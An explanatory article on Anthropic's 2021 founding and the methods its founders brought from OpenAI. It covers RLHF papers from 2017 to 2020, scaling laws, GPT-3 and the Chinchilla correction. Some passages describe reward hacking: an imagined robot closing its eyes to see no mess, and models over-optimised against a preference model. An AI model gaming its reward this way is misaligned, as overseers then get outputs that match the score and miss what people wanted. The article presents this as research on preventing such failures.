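# The founding of Anthropic in 2021 and the safety methods its founders brought from OpenAI

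## What can move when researchers change laboratories

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. Its founders had worked on safety, policy and building larger models at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. They resigned from December 2020 onward and started Anthropic in early 2021. In the following years, both companies trained models on human judgements, used fitted trends to decide how large a model to build, attacked their own systems to find faults and studied the computations inside them.

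The methods may overlap because the founders brought them from OpenAI, or because OpenAI's staff had described their work in papers that any competent group could read. Working out how much of each explanation is true requires a few terms and some evidence about how techniques spread in other fields.

### The methods

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and gradually change the weights to improve the predictions. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but this does not make it a useful assistant, because the most likely text to follow a question may be another question. In fine-tuning, developers train the same weights further, for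 a much shorter time, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or towards a narrower goal.

One such goal is to produce responses that people like. Developers ask people to choose the better of two responses, and they train a second model on many of these choices. This preference model, which OpenAI's papers call a reward model, can then give a numerical score to any response, including those no person has seen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

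A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. A group can know such a formula without adopting scaling-law practice, which is the habit some researchers have of training a series of models of increasing size, fitting the trend, and using it to decide what to train next.

In red-teaming, people or other models try to draw harmful behaviour from a system to find and measure its faults. They mostly do this by writing prompts and reading the responses. Interpretability researchers instead try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

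### Four things that can move or stay

People who say that a team "took its methods" to a new employer may mean any of four things, each of which transfers differently.

Published methods are those described in papers and other public documents. In a sense they cannot move, since the old laboratory, the new one and every competitor already have them. Tacit know-how is skill that researchers' papers do not fully convey, such as knowing which settings matter or what a training run looks like shortly before it fails. Researchers take it with them when they leave, though the old laboratory keeps some of it as long as some of their colleagues stay.

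Material assets (code, trained weights, data and computers) ordinarily belong to the employer, so a departing team has to build or buy its own. The last category is the priority an organisation gives a method, which includes how many people and how much computing time it gets and whether anyone may delay a release because of it. A company may never use a technique in its products, even if everyone there understands it, because nobody in charge asks for it. Researchers who found their own company can set its priorities from the first day, even if they start with no code or computers.

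### Copying the TEA laser

The best-known study of whether papers alone are enough to pass on a technique comes from physics. The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which earlier gas lasers could not do. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, set out to find every British laboratory that had built one or was trying to. He found seven by asking at each place who else was working on the laser, as he reports in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched research grant applications and papers citing the original work, but found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories from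 which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had got one to work.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, and they had plenty to read, since about thirteen papers citing the original article appeared each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged people with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved somebody spending a long period at the source laboratory.

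Competition was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories answered visitors' questions politely and truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little.

The source laboratories did not themselves know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins gave the example of a large capacitor. Someone who had seen another group's laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work, even though the diagram was correct. Source laboratories could also make a detail seem more important than it was. One passed on equations for the shape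 of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a laboratory that tried to meet that standard could not. Meanwhile a second British group had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

He also found that people could not learn to build the laser second-hand. Two of the people he interviewed described failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Every laboratory that served as a source had a working laser.

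Collins thought his case probably suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was so new that few of its skills had been part of anyone's training, and because much of the skill was built into equipment that an interviewer could see. He also did not claim that building from papers was impossible. One British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in constructing a more advanced version, so separate groups can reach nearly the same result at nearly the same time.

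Language models in 2020 partly resembled the TEA laser. The techniques were new, practitioners found much of what worked by trial, and the laboratories that knew most had commercial reasons to withhold some of it. But a laser has to be rebuilt from its drawings, whereas anyone who obtains a program has the program itself, so released code can include details that no article would mention. The parts of a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and laser laboratories already owned much of the equipment, so lack of money hardly explains the failures, though it might explain a great deal in the case of large language models. The British physicists were also outsiders, while Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. The laser study is therefore most relevant to a company that had only OpenAI's papers, and bears on the founders indirectly, by suggesting that they had something such a company lacked.

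### Analysts who changed banks

The laser study doesn't show how well people perform after they move. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda studied this among star security analysts, who write research on listed companies for large investors. Stars who changed employers did worse at once, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for those who joined firms with lesser capabilities and those who moved alone. Stars who moved between equivalent firms recovered after two years. Those who took colleagues with them or joined a better firm showed no significant decline in either the short or the long term. In an earlier version of the work, which drew on analysts' records from 1988 to 1996, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) interpreted the pattern as evidence that some skills are tied to the firm and others to the team.

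In a companion study, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks over the same nine years. They counted analysts as stars if they appeared in *Institutional Investor* magazine's yearly ranking, which is based on votes by money managers. They chose this profession because little else changes when an analyst switches jobs. Most stay in New York, follow the same industry and serve the same clients. Even so, 46% did poorly in the year after a move, and performance fell by about 20% on average. Again, stars who brought a team of analysts, salespeople and traders did better than those who came alone.

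Interviews gave some idea of what analysts who moved alone had lost. One who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company when his assistant at Merrill would have had it within an hour. He then found that the new bank lacked the sector data he was used to. He had kept his know-how but lost his material assets and a colleague.

Moving with a team does not guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 professionals with him to County NatWest Securities, and Groysberg and colleagues report that most of the stars had left within two years. It is also hard to infer cause from the comparison, because nobody assigned analysts at random to move alone or with colleagues. An analyst who can persuade a bank to hire a whole team may already be stronger, or may get better terms. And "no significant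 decline" means only that the researchers could not distinguish the change from chance, which does not show that nothing was lost.

Anthropic's founders moved with colleagues, which the study found to be the most favourable kind of move. But they went to a company that did not yet have a product or a computing cluster of its own, and moves to weaker firms were unfavourable. The study cannot show which effect would be stronger in their case. It also relied on money managers' votes, which rate people, while the question about Anthropic concerns methods. The founders had an advantage over stars who joined an established bank, who often met resentful colleagues who withheld information and had to unlearn old routines. People who start a company meet no incumbent staff and write the routines themselves.

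### When a method counts as moved

The founding group means the seven co-founders and everyone else who left OpenAI from December 2020 on and was working at Anthropic by the end of 2021. A method counts as moved if someone in this group had worked on it at OpenAI and Anthropic then used it in its own research or products. The evidence for the first condition is usually a paper's author list. The condition is needed because, in the laser study, people who knew about the device but had not built it could not pass it on. Citing an OpenAI paper is not enough to meet the second condition. If Anthropic used a method that nobody in the founding group had worked on at OpenAI, it is fairer to say that Anthropic took the method from the literature or developed it independently.

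A method can move to a new laboratory without affecting its products. It becomes production practice when a company uses it on a model that it offers to outside users, or requires it before releasing such a model. Even a good paper about an internal research model doesn't meet this definition. A rule that staff must red-team every new model before launch does, whether or not anyone publishes a paper about it.

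The lag is the time from a starting date to a method's first documented use in production. The choice of starting date can change the lag by years, so each figure needs its starting date stated. Two starting dates are useful. The lag from the first OpenAI paper on the method measures how long the idea took to reach users. The lag from January 2021 measures how long each company took after the split, when both could work from the same papers. If OpenAI already had the method in production by then, only Anthropic has a lag from that date.

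Either way the figure is an upper limit, because a company may use a method for months before announcing it. Most of the documents also come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing early and careful. Their statements are good evidence of what they chose to announce, but weaker evidence of why they did something or how much it mattered, so those questions require more reliance on outside sources.

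Anthropic's record has to be compared with OpenAI's. Viewed alone, it would make almost any method seem to have come from OpenAI, since one can always find a former OpenAI researcher to credit for a technique in a Claude model. But OpenAI kept the papers, the code, the computers and some of the people. If it brought the same method to its users at about the same time, the founders' move probably did little to speed up the method's release. If one company was much earlier, published knowledge cannot be the reason, because both had access to it. The likelier causes are the skills each company had after the split, its resources or the priority it gave the work.

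The comparison is imperfect because the departure also changed OpenAI, so a gap between the companies could come from what OpenAI lost as much as from what Anthropic gained. The two are also rivals, and a launch by one can lead the other to release something earlier than planned.

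## Training from human preferences at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

When the founding group resigned, OpenAI's researchers had been training models on human choices for more than three years and had published each main step. The largest model they had described training this way had 6.7 billion weights and was tuned only to summarise Reddit posts. The papers show what the group knew how to do at the end of 2020, and how much of it an outsider could have learned by reading them.

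OpenAI's work on human preferences addressed a problem that came mainly from outside the company. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic, were then at Google Brain, and John Schulman was the only one of the six authors at OpenAI. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, try something dangerous while learning, or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they do harm. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, which is called reward hacking. The fifth problem, scalable oversight, arises because the designers would prefer to reward work that satisfies somebody who inspects the office for hours, but nobody has time to do this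 for every training example. One suggested remedy was to train a model to predict the reward from a limited number of judgements and to use its predictions everywhere else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which is critical of the list, matches three of the five problems to real cases and concentrates on aspects that such frameworks do not adequately address.

### Robots and Atari games, 2017

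By June 2017 Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of the six, were at OpenAI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried the remedy. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, usually a number that a programmer has defined, such as the score in a game. The researchers withheld this number from the program, and in the Atari games they blacked out the score on the screen. Instead, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened.

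While the program acted and learned from the predicted reward, the software sent pairs of clips to a person, and the reward predictor, a small neural network, kept adjusting to fit all the answers so far. The software picked the pairs on which several copies of the predictor disagreed most. The researchers called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

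With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game's own score gave the program too little to learn from. On Qbert it never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900 answers, given in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. The experiments were small. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, and the researchers gave the answers themselves for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip.

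Human judgement had become cheap enough to use on the reinforcement-learning systems of the day, which mattered for later work. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the American minimum wage.

One failure also affected the later work. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start instead of throughout training, the predictor learned only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The researchers concluded that people needed to keep giving feedback while the program learned.

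### The loss, with an example

The rule for learning from a choice comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and it resembles the Elo ratings that chess players use. Suppose the preference model gives response A the score a and response B the score b. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and if the person does choose A, the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

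loss = −ln P

If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, so P, the predicted probability that the person chooses A, is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27. Training raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the other, with a push proportional to 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. If the person chose A and the scores moved to 2 and 0, P would rise to 0.88 and the loss would fall to 0.13.

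Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted probability, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same result as 1.5 and 0.5. Researchers therefore shift the scores after training, for example so that human-written summaries average zero. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes click the wrong option even when the choice is obvious. This assumption keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken answer can add at most about 3 to the loss.

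### GPT-2, 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method from games to text. They used a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers, working through the data company Scale AI, picked the best of four responses, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt. The loss follows the same rule, with four scores in the sum instead of two.

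The preference model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced one number. A second copy of GPT-2 then went through reinforcement learning. It wrote a response to a prompt, the preference model scored the whole response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the second copy's weights in small steps to make responses that scored better than expected more likely. The second copy wrote two million responses during a run, while people had answered at most 60,000 questions, so nearly all the reward came from the preference model's predictions.

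The researchers did not let it chase the score freely. The reward for a response was

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

where r is the preference model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, ρ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained model has become 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the logarithm is 2, and with β at 0.05 the response loses 0.1 from its score. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The idea was not OpenAI's own, since Ziegler and colleagues took it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others.

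The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text people have judged, because the preference model's scores are less reliable on other text. It also keeps the text readable. In a test that used an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward, a model trained without the penalty wrote continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Training the model to write in a given style took only 5,000 answers from labellers. They preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones, and 20,000 answers gave no clear improvement. The summaries, from models trained on 60,000 answers, looked even better at first. Labellers preferred them to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

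OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that a model trained on labellers' preferences to summarise text had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preambles. Labellers liked a summary made of the source's first three sentences even more. The instructions had asked them to penalise inaccuracy, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of each kind and found that 26 for Reddit and 29 for news contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained directly on human-written summaries. But it is also quick to check whether a summary has been copied, and the labellers may have relied on that. The researchers found the results worrying and wrote that the labellers' preferences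 "did not always match our own".

### Reddit summaries, 2020

In September 2020, several of the same people tried summarising again with larger models and a different way of collecting answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, built in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model. They first trained each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained a preference model of the same size, and then ran PPO with the KL penalty for a million summaries. They gathered 64,832 comparisons of summary pairs in total.

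Labellers preferred the smaller tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only on the users' summaries, reached 43%. The larger tuned model reached about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave its summaries the top score 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written ones. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it had not been fine-tuned on any.

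The experiment was not quite fair to the older method of training a model to imitate human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons, but could not spend the same amount on having people write excellent summaries. The experiment showed that tuning on comparisons beat training on existing summaries, but not which use of the labellers' time was better.

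The team also trained seven preference models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Better preference models therefore depended on training larger language models, which other people at OpenAI specialised in.

### What the formulas left out

Most of the changes between 2019 and 2020 were in how OpenAI handled labellers. Ziegler and colleagues had collected answers continuously during training, as the Pong failure suggested they should. This meant Scale's workers had to answer quickly, and by the time a careless worker was identified, the preference model might already have trained on that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. When choosing the best of four responses, the researchers agreed with each other about 60%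 of the time but with the labellers only 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches, retraining between batches on all the answers so far. They did many comparisons themselves before writing any instructions. They then put each labeller through paid training and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers wrote down what they understood from a summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers. The team also ran a chat room, held office hours, and occasionally made video calls about disagreements. It paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

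On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These comparisons were between two summaries, where guessing gives 50% agreement, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2019. Leaving out answers that labellers had marked as uncertain made the preference model worse, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve it.

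Even a good preference model fails if training pushes too hard against it, a problem called over-optimisation. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this in 2016, and Stiennon and colleagues measured it. They trained a range of models against one preference model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light training. With more training, the predicted scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the preference model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less.

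The KL divergence is sensitive to β, which sets the strength of the penalty. For three versions of the smaller model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19. The final run of that size used 0.05 and ended at 18, so the penalty took 0.9 off the average summary's score. By the loss formula, a gap of 0.9 between two summaries implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 71% of the time, so the penalty was substantial. The team also sent summaries from heavily trained models back to the labellers and used more than 8,000 comparisons between pairs of them to train the last preference model.

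The preference model still had odd biases. About two thirds of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people usually want advice. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where people usually don't, the smaller preference model favoured a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end about 66% of the time.

The best-known mistake, described in the 2019 paper, was a bug that someone on Ziegler's team introduced while tidying the code. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured what labellers disliked. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to spot, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent while its sentiment became negative. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run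 and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, so that labellers could halt training that had gone wrong.

### What a reader could have rebuilt by the end of 2020

Outsiders could learn much of the method from these papers, which gave the formulas, most of the numerical settings and long extracts from the instructions to labellers. Ziegler and colleagues left the minus sign out of their printed loss, but a competent reader would have corrected it. They also released some of their labels and working code for the preference model and the reinforcement learning. The code ran only with the smallest GPT-2, which had 124 million weights, and only with labellers' answers collected in advance. A careful reader could probably have used it to train a small model to write more cheerful continuations.

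The 2020 results were much harder for outsiders to reproduce. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons and code for running the 1.3-billion-weight models, but did not list the larger model or any training code. An outsider would first have needed a comparable language model, and OpenAI had trained its own on 200 to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Fine-tuning the larger model with reinforcement learning then took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 specialised processors for a day.

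Some of the necessary skill was also not written down. Stiennon and colleagues chose the learning rates for PPO, which control how much the weights change at each step, through "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". Their instructions to labellers listed the qualities of a good summary, then warned that weighing them was something "you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Collins's physicists relied on similar unwritten knowledge. The released comparisons let outsiders skip the labelling, but only for summaries of Reddit posts. Anyone who wanted a model to answer questions or hold a conversation would have had to recruit and train their own labellers.

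Later work by outsiders gives some idea of how difficult the 2020 results were to reproduce. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) presents what its authors call a high-fidelity reproduction, using the openly available Pythia models and a cluster of newer chips belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. It appeared three and a half years after the original, and much of it documents implementation details that its authors thought other researchers needed. The delay is an imperfect measure of missing know-how, because outsiders had also lacked suitable open models and computers, and a company that succeeded earlier might have kept quiet. The task has since become a standard exercise. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses the Reddit summaries and PPO as a baseline to improve on.

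Some of Anthropic's founders knew these methods first-hand. Amodei was an author of all three OpenAI papers and Tom Brown of the first two. Stiennon and colleagues thank Brown and Ben Mann, both later co-founders, among those who trained and evaluated the language models that their work started from. The labellers' website stayed at OpenAI, whose researchers went on to train models to follow many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes that work.

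## Scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

The preference models in OpenAI's summarising experiments became more accurate when the team built them from larger language models. The second skill the founding group took to Anthropic was building larger models and predicting how well they would perform before training them. According to The New Indian Express, Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team and a team that studied scaling laws. His closest collaborators on scaling were Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI. All three co-founded Anthropic.

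### How large a batch to use

Developers can train a large model in a reasonable time only by spreading the work over many processors. At each step they run a batch of examples through the network and calculate how the weights should change to reduce the loss on each example. They then update the weights using the average of these changes, called the gradient. Each processor can take part of the batch, so larger batches let more processors work at once. In 2018 nobody could predict how large a batch was worth using. Researchers had found the limits by trial and error, settling on thousands or tens of thousands of examples for image recognition and more than a million for the OpenAI program that played the video game Dota 2. For several years they trained image and Atari models with much smaller batches than they could have used.

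McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a cheap measurement that predicts the limit. The examples in a batch disagree about how the weights should change. In a small batch this disagreement swamps the average, so a bigger batch makes each step much better. In a very large batch, the average is already almost the same as it would be over all the data, and adding examples wastes computing. The turning point is the gradient noise scale, which is roughly

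S = (variance of the gradient between examples) / (squared length of the average gradient)

With a batch of b examples, each step makes this share of the greatest progress that any batch could give:

share = 1 / (1 + S / b)

If S is 1,000, each step makes 9% of the possible progress with a batch of 100, 50% with a batch of 1,000 and 91% with a batch of 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times the computing per step and makes each step 5.5 times as productive. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes ten times the computing again but makes each step only 1.8 times as productive.

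The researchers acknowledged that their derivation made "many unfounded assumptions". In tests on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling, Atari games and Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch size to the right order of magnitude. They also found that the noise scale grew during training, because it depends on how well the model performs.

### The formulas of 2020

In January 2020, Kaplan and McCandlish applied the same approach to a much more expensive decision, the size of the model itself. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between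 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they plotted the loss against size, data or computing on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to straight lines. Three formulas describe them:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the amount of computing in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Each formula holds only when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance.

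By the first formula, a model with 1 billion weights reaches a loss of 2.38. Using ten times as many weights multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, lowering it to 1.99. The typical probability of the correct next token rises from about 9% to 14%. Ten times the data lowers the loss by 20%, and ten times the computing lowers it by only 11%. Since the exponent for computing is one twentieth, halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing.

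These returns are small but regular enough to plan around. The trend with model size held over six orders of magnitude, and the loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, improved along with it. When the researchers made the network deeper or wider while keeping the number of weights the same, the loss changed by only a few percent. A laboratory could therefore focus less on network design and more on how to use its computing power.

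Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total computing C is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the computing should use 5.4 times the weights but only 1.9 times the tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They recommended training very large models and stopping early, when the loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. They estimated that this would take 65% less computing than the usual practice of training a smaller model until it had almost stopped improving.

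Joel Hestness and others had published similar trends in 2017, but concluded that data should grow faster than model size, while Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it should grow more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain their formulas. They also found that the formulas contradicted one another when extended far enough. Their recipe adds data so slowly that, at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion weights, the formula for computing predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows. At least one formula had to fail by then, though they thought the contradiction could appear at a point ten times higher or lower.

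### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model Kaplan and colleagues had trained. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her 2025 book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some OpenAI researchers doubted this would work, and others wanted to scale up more gradually. Outside the company, some researchers had recently argued that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was the wrong way to make progress.

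*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The scaling-law analysis led the team to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. They credited Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving and with using the formulas to guide its size and amount of training data, and credited Amodei with designing and leading the research. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders were among the 31 authors.

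The bet paid off by the researchers' own measure, the loss, which followed the earlier trend for two more orders of magnitude of computing, with at most a slight bend at the end. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop-days, which was within the range where Kaplan and colleagues thought their formulas might fail.

As loss fell, the models also gained abilities. The researchers gave GPT-3 an instruction and up to about a hundred worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning it for each task. It answered 71% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 68% for a fine-tuned system that could look up information. On questions people had typed into a search engine, it scored 30%, compared with 37% for a fine-tuned model that answered from memory. It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another.

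A bug in the software that removed test questions from GPT-3's training text left some of them in. Retraining was too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect by comparing GPT-3's scores on the full tests with its scores on questions that did not appear in the training text. They mostly found little difference.

Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for all eight models. They also described filtering web pages with a classifier trained to recognise pages that resembled a better collection. Anyone reproducing the models still had to write software that could split one model across thousands of processors. Seven people had built OpenAI's version, which stayed at the company. Three of them, Amodei, Brown and Mann, later worked at Anthropic.

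The researchers also wrote that a model that only predicts text would probably hit limits, partly because its training gives every token the same importance. They suggested learning the objective from people as one way forward. Some of them had tried this method, called preference training, on GPT-2 the year before.

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the trends belonged to language or to the method. They trained the same type of network on images, video, images with captions, and mathematical problems that a computer had generated. Their formula adds a floor to the earlier one:

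L = L∞ + (x0 / x)^α

Here x is the model size or the amount of computing, x0 is a fitted constant, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, because some of the data is unpredictable. The exponent α varied with the kind of data, but the best model size grew at nearly the same rate for every kind, roughly as the amount of computing to the power 0.7. This surprised the researchers and seemed to confirm the advice to use most of any additional computing to make the model larger.

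They found that image models kept getting better at classifying pictures after their loss had almost reached its lowest possible value, so a tiny improvement in loss could still matter a great deal. They also found that larger models did better on mathematics problems harder than any in their training, but only because those models had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

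The contradiction from the January paper appeared again with small images. Henighan and colleagues did not know how to resolve it, but they suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

### Fit the line, then choose the run

To produce and use the published scaling-law formulas, a team first trains a series of small models that differ in size and as little as possible in anything else. It has to choose a batch size and a learning rate for each one, because a badly tuned model would perform worse than its size allows and distort the trend. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale during training to help choose the batch size. The batch size rose from half a million tokens for the smallest model to 3.2 million for the largest, while the learning rate fell tenfold.

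The team then plots each model's loss against its size or the computing used to train it, on logarithmic axes, and fits a line. It extends the line to the largest run it can do to predict that run's loss. It uses the small models in the same way to settle other choices, such as how many tokens to train on per weight, before it commits most of its computing to one large run.

The line remains useful after the run starts. A bug in neural network code seldom stops the program, and often it only makes the model learn slightly worse. Without a prediction, nobody can tell that a loss of 2.1 should have been 2.0. If the loss is above the line, the team can treat that as a sign that something is wrong and look for the cause.

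The papers contain examples of this kind of diagnosis but no instructions for it. When the image models deviated visibly from their trend, Henighan and colleagues traced the problem to a few runs that had become unstable. They suspected that their smallest video models were off the trend because the sequences had about as many tokens as the models had weights. Kaplan and colleagues at first found that the loss seemed to depend heavily on the number of layers, but when they stopped counting the weights that encode the vocabulary, nearly all the models fell on a single line. Telling a bug from a poor setting or a real limit takes experience with many runs, which is easier to bring to a new company than to learn from a paper.

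### The Chinchilla correction

Following the recipe required no such experience, and it spread easily through print, unlike the knowledge needed to build a TEA laser. The recipe was wrong, but other companies soon followed it. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion weights, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had. MT-NLG, with 530 billion weights, trained on 270 billion tokens.

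For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of computing in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, varied the size while keeping the computing fixed, which gave a loss curve with a clear lowest point for each amount of computing, and fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

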